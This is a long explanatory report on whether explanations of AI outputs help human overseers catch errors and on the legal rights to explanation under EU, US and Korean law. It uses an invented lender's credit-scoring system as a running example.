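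| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with an image explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with an image explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. The explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not restore accuracy even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted that the biased models relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

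*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

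It did matter whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

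### Newer evidence

The most direct recent estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined experiments from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people given AI advice alone. This means the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

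The true effect may be even smaller. In the experiments with the lowest risk of bias it was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the type of explanation made no significant difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts nevertheless rated counterfactuals above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

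In a newer study, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in 2024, people with AI did better overall than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. But this time, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

That finding does not overturn the earlier one. It compares different experiments, which may differ in much besides the explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. The gain is also measured against people without AI, and people can achieve it just by following a strong model more often. Haag's comparison suits the loan officer's situation better because it holds the AI advice constant and adds an explanation.

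Language models can write a persuasive explanation for any output. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw the model's reasons, written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

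None of the styles meaningfully changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive texts may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though Marusich and colleagues call this finding exploratory.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing people the answer first and then the explanation. On a hard task, people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose over these stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting every answer.

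Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants could not easily check. They showed high school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
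| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments both persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. With written reasoning, people accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones.

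However, each row covers only 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers. A 7-point gap between two rows, like the one in favour of showing both sides, amounts to about seven judgments and could be chance.

### Professionals in hiring, lending and medicine

Some of the clearest evidence about recruiters and loan officers, who have experience that online participants lack, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan.

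A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both. A LIME-based explanation on the screen showed how each fact about an applicant affected the grade. With the discriminatory AI, a professional might see two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers had told the professionals using this AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

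The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They had somewhat favoured women without AI, but their choices disadvantaged women when they used the discriminatory AI. Interpreting this screen required no technical knowledge.

Still, the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when its overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, they chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. They also overrode the fair AI, partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality. But they rejected discriminatory advice no more readily than fair advice.

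Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Everyone with an AI saw explanations, so the results do not show whether people would have done worse without them. The professionals also had a financial incentive to follow the AI. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned the most by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. People in real companies face that pressure too. In later interviews, participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

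The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Most of the benefit came from the prediction, as it did for the members of the public, although medical specialists have more reason to trust their own eyes.

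These were all constructed tests. A session of 12 or 25 cases cannot show whether an officer who uses one system for a year would learn where it goes wrong or stop looking for errors.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than checking the output. A loan officer who reads "missed payment in March" can open the payment record, and a recruiter who reads "no evidence of SQL" can search the CV. With "High debt: 15 points", the loan officer can check the debt but can't tell whether 15 points is reasonable.

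Bansal and colleagues gave participants tasks that included LSAT questions, where checking an argument for an answer takes nearly as much thought as solving the question. When participants described how they had worked, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, and only 2% did so for the LSAT questions.

On book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise. The researchers suggest that participants noticed a few clear mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

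People can also correct an output if they have information that the model lacks. Suppose the officer has a bank statement showing that the applicant has just paid off a debt. She can use an explanation that lists the facts behind the score to check whether the repayment is already included. The statement lets her improve on the score, but without the list she might count the repayment twice.

When users have no quick way to check an output and no extra knowledge, an explanation mostly gives them a reason to agree with it. Earlier research cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that non-experts were more prone to over-reliance. It also found that a wrong visual explanation and a wrong written one could reinforce each other, whereas people were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted. A provider that merges every explanation into one confident paragraph may therefore hide conflicts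 that would have led users to question the output.

### Deciding first, showing doubt and showing evidence

If explanations do so little on average, a lender may get more from changing how the officer works with the score, for example by having her make her own assessment before she sees it. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as interrupting quick judgments at the moment of decision so that people think analytically.

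In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate all the apartment prices before telling them there was a model. Participants who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Asking loan officers to make their own estimates first would take time, and an officer in a hurry could enter a token guess.

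A fourth experiment tested a simpler remedy, an on-screen warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Among participants who saw it, the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared. Such a warning doesn't have to explain the model, because its only purpose is to show the officer which file to check again.

The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did as well as those who also saw an explanation. Marusich and colleagues report that people in their earlier experiment made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of displayed confidence. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence scores adjusted people's trust but did not make their decisions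 more accurate.

One reason is that a confidence score cannot distinguish right outputs from wrong ones that have the same score. The officer can still use the score to decide where to spend her time.

Language models add another problem because they can state wrong answers very confidently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of overreliance by combining how often a model is confidently wrong with how often people rely on confident wording. The risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, but the calculation would work for a new one.

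A system can also show evidence instead of reasons. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 with general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in the AI's text. This fits the pattern that easy checks help, because a source gives people something to compare with the answer. For the officer, the equivalent is a link from "missed payment" to the entry in the file.

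Showing arguments on both sides is less well supported. It did best in the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, but Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar with about 100 people per group. In one version, the AI explained the alternative answer only when it had low confidence in its own. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because doubting the AI helped only if they could then find the right answer themselves.

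Training might teach people when to doubt an AI's output. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that human learning determines whether people and AI do better together. Learning needs feedback, but practicing with feedback doesn't always improve people's judgment. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants found out after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still did not raise their accuracy over 20 cases.

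A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. Practice on old loans with known outcomes would give her quicker feedback. The lender could include some wrong AI recommendations and show her afterwards which of them she followed.

Another possibility is to divide the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed better results, even compared with the better of the two alone. This finding is also exploratory, but it suggests that the lender could have the software estimate the risk from the file and the officer check whether the file is correct and complete.

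### Does an overseer who can interpret an output catch its errors?

The AI Act assumes that overseers who understand a system's outputs can catch some of its errors. The experiments give little support to the stronger claim that people given an explanation will catch them. The clearest evidence comes from the biased medical models and the discriminatory hiring advice. In both cases, the explanations showed the fault to people with relevant professional experience, but most of the harm to their decisions remained.

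The duty to provide interpretable outputs still has a purpose despite these results. The experiments mainly tested explanations of how a model reached an output, and the participants already knew what the AI was predicting. Knowing what the AI is predicting may well be necessary for oversight, even though adding an explanation is clearly not sufficient.

A harder problem for the law is that the effect of combining people with AI depends on which of them is more accurate. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. If a system outperforms the average officer, an officer who oversees it may well make its results worse, unless she intervenes only where she has information that the system lacks.

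Oversight has purposes besides accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, and that a provider and an overseer may disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can fill in the table's rows for right and wrong outputs. That makes it hard to prove that automation bias influenced an overseer, and the paper considers expert testimony the only workable way to prove it for now.

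For many errors, though, the right answer is clear enough to test whether an explanation helps people catch them. A lender can put 20 known errors among 100 old files and count how many its officers catch with and without the explanation on the screen. If they miss 12 of the 20 either way, the explanation has not made them better at catching errors, however clear they find it.

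## What the people affected by a decision must be told

An applicant who learns what counted against them can object, which can expose an error that the loan officer missed. In the EU, the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and consumer credit rules can all entitle applicants to an explanation. Which of these applies depends mainly on how much a human was involved in the decision.

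### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives an affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the lender, if four conditions are met:

- The system is high-risk and belongs to a field listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or recruitment. Critical infrastructure is on the list, but Article 86 excludes it. AI in medical devices is high-risk under a different annex, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.
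- The deployer took the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. A person may have been involved. Recital 171 speaks of decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a lender might argue that the score was only a minor factor.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording refers to their own view, so they do not seem to have to prove the harm first.

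The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The role covers whether the software decided, recommended or only supplied a score, and what the officer did with the result. The main elements are those of the decision rather than the output, so they should include the lender's 25% threshold and anything the officer took into account herself.

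Schnurr reads this as giving no right to an explanation of the output itself. That seems too narrow for a refusal that rests almost entirely on a score, because the lender could hardly give the main elements of the decision without naming the facts that produced the 40%. By contrast, in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data and how the system used them to reach the outcome.

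Article 86 sets no deadline or format. Recital 93, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, adds that deployers should mention this right when they tell people that a high-risk system is in use. Under the article's last two paragraphs, EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The 2026 amendment left unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. Article 113, which Eduverse sets out in its amended form, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The natural reading is that no system meets the first condition until 2 December 2027, so the right covers no systems before then.

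Even after that date, the exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly covers deployers as well as providers, so someone refused a loan in 2028 on the basis of such a system may have no claim under Article 86. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Two national courts have already asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about Article 86. In one case, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the article covered automatic billing. The Bulgarian court referred 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had structural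 problems besides timing. Phone bills are an odd test of the article, since Annex III does not obviously include them.

### The older right in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions and about their significance and expected consequences.

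What people must be told depends on whether the decision was "solely" automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and connects an €825 million fine against Uber with Article 22. An officer who confirms every refusal without opening the file would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

A lender could avoid the rule by buying scores from a credit agency. The agency could say that it only calculates the score, and the lender could say that a person makes the decision. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the court noted that the lender would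 probably not have the information needed to explain the score.

For loans, a third source is now the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the decision. Its national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. National law may have required explanations earlier. DELab's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union* points to Polish banking law, which already makes lenders explain creditworthiness assessments in writing on request.

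| How the lender decides | Main source of the applicant's right | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses everyone at 25% or more | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22, and the Consumer Credit Directive | Lender |
| The officer weighs the score against the file | Consumer Credit Directive | Lender |
| The lender draws strongly on a score from a credit agency | GDPR for the score, the directive for the lender's assessment | Credit agency and lender |

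Other EU law takes precedence over Article 86, so the article will probably matter less for consumer loans than for recruitment, where a person usually makes the final choice and no similar directive applies. AlgoSoc also expects the article to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority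 responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied.

CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

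The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), but it did not adopt the expert's list. Even if its model is complex, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard.

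This standard exists because CK has a right to contest the decision, and she can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A formula with several hundred terms would be complete and accurate, but it would still leave her unable to say what was wrong. The invented lender's four-row table is also a formula, but anyone can read it, so this objection would hardly apply to it.

The CJEU also suggested that it might be transparent enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but it left that assessment to the national court. The lender would tell its applicant, "Without the missed payment, your risk would have been 10%, and without the high debt 15%." This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term.

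A chart of SHAP values does not show how the result would have changed if the applicant's details had been different, so a lender that sends one should also give the scores the model produces when those details are changed.

An explanation under Article 15(1)(h) also does not have to prove that the data are correct. The CJEU noted that people can check their data through the general right of access in the same article. The applicant whose file wrongly includes another customer's late instalment may therefore need the explanation to learn that a missed payment counted, and a copy of the file to find out which payment it was.

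Under the CJEU's ruling, an agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

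### Later rulings and proposed changes

German courts have since had to decide how much detail this requires. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, ordered a credit agency to disclose which stored data it had used for a woman's scores and how heavily it had weighted each item. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, was more cautious in four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026.

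Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but that the court's reasoning largely helps consumers. When a score was decisive in a company's decision to accept or reject a customer, SCHUFA must tell that customer how it assessed each category of data, such as past defaults or the length of a credit history, and how much each assessment counted relative to the others. It cannot withhold this explanation merely by calling the method a secret. In 2014 the same court had treated the formula, the weights and the comparison groups as protected secrets, according to a presentation by Blasek (2025).

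The cases now return to the court in Dresden, which must check whether each score was decisive. The claimants must also rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The Federal Court of Justice doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A June 2026 ruling on gesetzefinden.at (2026) confirms that in Austria, too, the right depends on whether the score played a decisive role in someone's decision.

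The German claimants received their scores in 2023. SCHUFA replaced its scoring method on 17 March 2026, as Huertas describes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Any explanation the claimants eventually win will therefore concern a method that SCHUFA no longer uses. An agency can give such an explanation only if it has kept the old version and its records.

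In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. The new wording of Article 22 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might argue that this covers someone who asks for an explanation in order to contest a decision. That argument looks weak because the CJEU treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

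### Specific reasons in US credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, whether or not they use an algorithm. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score, or citing internal policy, is not specific enough.

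The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the reasons that actually counted in its decision, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A US notice can be much less detailed than the explanation the CJEU requires, but many more people receive one, because the duty to send it does not depend on how automated the decision was.

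The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. At the invented lender, these are the borrowers in the 15% row, who have a missed payment but no high debt. The applicant differs from them only in the debt, so the notice would give "high debt" as the sole reason, and the applicant would not learn of the other customer's late instalment. Comparing the applicant with all applicants, which the commentary also accepts, would give both the debt and the missed payment as reasons. The choice of comparison group affects the explanation just as the choice of reference does for SHAP, and here it determines whether someone discovers a mistake.

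A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this. If a refusal is based on a credit agency's report, the lender must name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. This does not help if the error is in the lender's own file.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. The first, from 2022, says that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to identify them. The second, from 2023, says that a lender may not choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that is not the actual reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

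### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan screening and recruitment. Operators must plan how they will explain, as far as is technically feasible, a system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. The country's data protection law also lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse the decision.

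Korean law, unlike EU law, requires an explanation only as far as is technically feasible. A Korean operator with a very complex model could therefore argue that a fuller explanation isn't possible. The CJEU has ruled out that argument under the GDPR, so a company that cannot explain its automated decisions has to change the model or stop automating them.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the invented lender counts debts above €10,000 as high, and its applicant owes €14,000. The officer could see this before she decides:

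In an example loan decision, a model estimates a 40% risk that the applicant will default, which means missing three instalments within two years. Of 100 past borrowers with the same score, 40 defaulted. Only 4 of the 20 self-employed borrowers among them did, but that group is small. The model used the applicant's debt of €14,000 (credit report, 3 November) and one missed payment (14 March, open record). It does not use income, job or savings. If the missed payment is an error, the estimated risk falls to 10%, and if the high debt is an error, it falls to 15%. The lender's policy is to refuse loans at a risk of 25% or more, but the loan officer may approve the loan if they have evidence that the model lacks, and must record the reason.

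If she refuses, the applicant could receive this letter:

> We have refused your loan application. A loan officer made the decision, relying mainly on a computer score that put the risk of you missing three instalments within two years at 40%. We refuse loans at 25% or more, a limit we set ourselves, and the officer found no information that justified an exception. Two facts produced the score: your debts of €14,000, which are above €10,000, and a payment due on 14 March that our records show as missed. The score would have been 10% without the missed payment, or 15% with debts of €10,000 or less, both below our limit. If you made the March payment, you can send us a bank statement and a different officer will review the decision. You can also ask for a copy of your data or complain to the data protection authority. If you plan to reduce your debts and apply again, we suggest checking with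 us first, because our scoring may change.

An applicant who received a copy of the loan officer's screen would learn how often other borrowers defaulted, but not who refused the loan, whether the officer considered an exception, or where to send the bank statement. The screen can't include the officer's reasons because she sees it before she decides.

The letter would be just as unhelpful to the officer. It contains nothing about how often the score is right or for whom it may be wrong, so it gives her no reason to doubt the 40%. It also justifies the refusal as if it were already settled, so an officer who read it before making up her mind might simply agree.

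Sovrano and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the text of the Act. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be short and name only the facts that mattered to the decision, but it need not cover the model's whole reasoning. Articles 13 and 14 call for reasonably complete information, which need not be short.

Sovrano and colleagues also score ten explanation methods against these demands, and SHAP comes first for Article 86 with 0.8 out of 1. That ranking deserves some caution because they assigned the underlying marks themselves after reviewing the literature, and they stress that the scores do not prove compliance. The marks also do not measure whether an applicant can tell what would have changed the result, the kind of information the CJEU singled out.

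### What the lender has to add

The lender can take part of the letter from the software firm, but not the parts about its own decision:

| Part of the letter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What the 40% predicts, and what counts as high debt | The firm's instructions for use |
| Which facts the model used, and the scores of 10% and 15% | The firm's software |
| The debt of €14,000 and the payment of 14 March | The lender's file |
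| The 25% limit | The lender's policy |
| The officer's part in the decision, and why she made no exception | The officer's notes |
| How to object, and who will review the case | The lender's procedures |

The second and fourth rows have to be used together. The software can calculate that the risk would have been 15% with less debt, but the statement "we would have approved the loan" also depends on the lender's limit. If the lender changes the limit and the firm's template still contains the old one, the letter will be false even though every score in it is right.

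The officer's notes are the easiest part to leave out. If she refuses the loan partly because the applicant seemed evasive on the phone, a letter generated from the software alone would give the model's two facts but omit one of the main elements of the decision.

### Gaming

Lenders worry that applicants who know which factors count will change them without becoming safer borrowers. The applicant could borrow €4,000 from a relative, pay down the recorded debt and reapply. The score would fall from 40% to 15%, although they would owe as much as before.

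The risk of manipulation is real for facts that people can easily change and lenders struggle to check. It is much weaker for a missed payment, which applicants cannot undo, and an applicant who really pays off debt has done what the lender wants. The objection justifies asking where the money came from or choosing inputs that are harder to manipulate, but not withholding reasons from someone who may be the victim of a clerical error. US lenders have given reasons for about half a century and still rely heavily on scores.

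### Trade secrets

How much of a model an explanation reveals depends on how many inputs the model has. The applicant's letter discloses three of the invented lender's four rows, with scores of 40%, 15% and 10%. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the same letter would disclose three of them. Competitors could pool letters, but they would need a great many to reconstruct a model with hundreds of inputs.

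Secrecy is therefore a much stronger argument against handing over formulas and weights than against explaining individual cases. Applicants usually lose little if a formula stays secret, because the CJEU considers a formula a poor explanation. Auditors checking whether the explanations are true do need this material, and sending it to the authority or court suits that purpose.

### Explanations that lead nowhere

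An explanation can be accurate and still not help a person act on it. BEUC wants explanations to give people enough information to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It also wants deployers who decline to explain a decision to give reasons within a short, fixed time. This would fill a gap, as Article 86 sets no deadline.

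A letter about one case can't be expected to reveal biased data, because the bias usually shows up only in results for whole groups. Consumer organisations and authorities need those group figures, and a right held by individuals is a poor way to obtain them.

A more serious weakness is that Article 86 gives people no right to have the decision reviewed. Suppose a recruiter rejects the engineer with the PostgreSQL experience and explains, when asked, that the system found no evidence of SQL. She can easily show that this is wrong. But because a person, not the system, made the decision, the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions probably does not apply, and Article 86 does not oblige the recruiter to read her CV again. She could complain to an authority, but a misread CV is not necessarily a breach of the Act.

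The explanation is still useful to her because she can reply to it, and a sensible recruiter will want to hear her reply. It could also be evidence if she suspects discrimination. For a refused loan, the Consumer Credit Directive also lets the applicant ask for a review. A deployer in any other field can offer a review voluntarily by naming in the letter someone with the authority to change the decision.

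## How providers and deployers can show compliance

The software firm and the lender may have to convince an authority that loan officers can interpret the scores. They will produce much of the evidence themselves, because Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems assess their own conformity without an outside body. The Act sets out what they must achieve but gives little detail on how to prove it. European standards and Commission guidelines are supposed to explain this, but most are not ready.

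### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission asks recognised standards bodies to write these standards, and that providers may choose whether to use them. If the Official Journal has cited a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider that does not follow such a standard has to show directly that its design satisfies Article 13.

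In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to produce standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one, which is given as August 2025 in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) and as August 2026 in a slide deck from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They had already stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

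So far the Official Journal has cited one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286:2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, meaning the internal procedures for building and checking AI systems. Following it does not give the software firm a presumption that officers can interpret the 40%.

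### The drafts on transparency and human oversight

The two draft European standards (marked "prEN") most relevant to interpreting outputs are prEN 18229-2, on transparency, and prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. Checking the titles helps when looking them up, because the numbering has changed. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness, and groups transparency, human oversight and logging under 18229-1.

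The oversight draft has reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment on the text. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The working group must now address the comments before the final standard can be published and cited in the Official Journal. The transparency draft was still in development in October 2026, like every other standard in the request except the one on quality management.

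The rules for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, almost 14 months after the German enquiry closed, which may be enough time. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) already listed the quality management standard as published, and the citation followed about three months later. But after two missed deadlines, the software firm would be unwise to design its product around a presumption that may not exist when the duties start.

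The oversight draft's contents list at least shows which topics the draft covers. There are clauses on "output interpretation support" for the people who oversee a system, on training material for them, and on testing for automation bias. Other headings cover reaction times, overload, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. The clause on testing for automation bias is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed experimental procedure. The German edition costs at least €105.20.

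Neither draft is specific to a sector, so the firm will still have to work out what a loan officer needs to see. Both are mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the lender can't rely on them to settle its own duties, such as training its officers.

Outsiders have also had trouble following how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission on 27 November 2026.

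In the meantime, providers can use international standards. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, on explainability and interpretability, and ISO/IEC 12792:2025, on types of transparency information. These standards may help a provider organise its evidence, but they create no presumption of conformity unless they are cited in the Official Journal.

### What the Commission has issued

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets of guidelines and templates that it planned for 2026. One covers the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14, and another covers the obligations of providers and deployers. There is no clear sign that the Commission has issued either.

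The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the draft was due on 2 February, came out on 19 May and was open for comment until 23 June. The draft can help the software firm establish whether the rules cover its product, but it can't help the firm decide what the officer's screen should contain.

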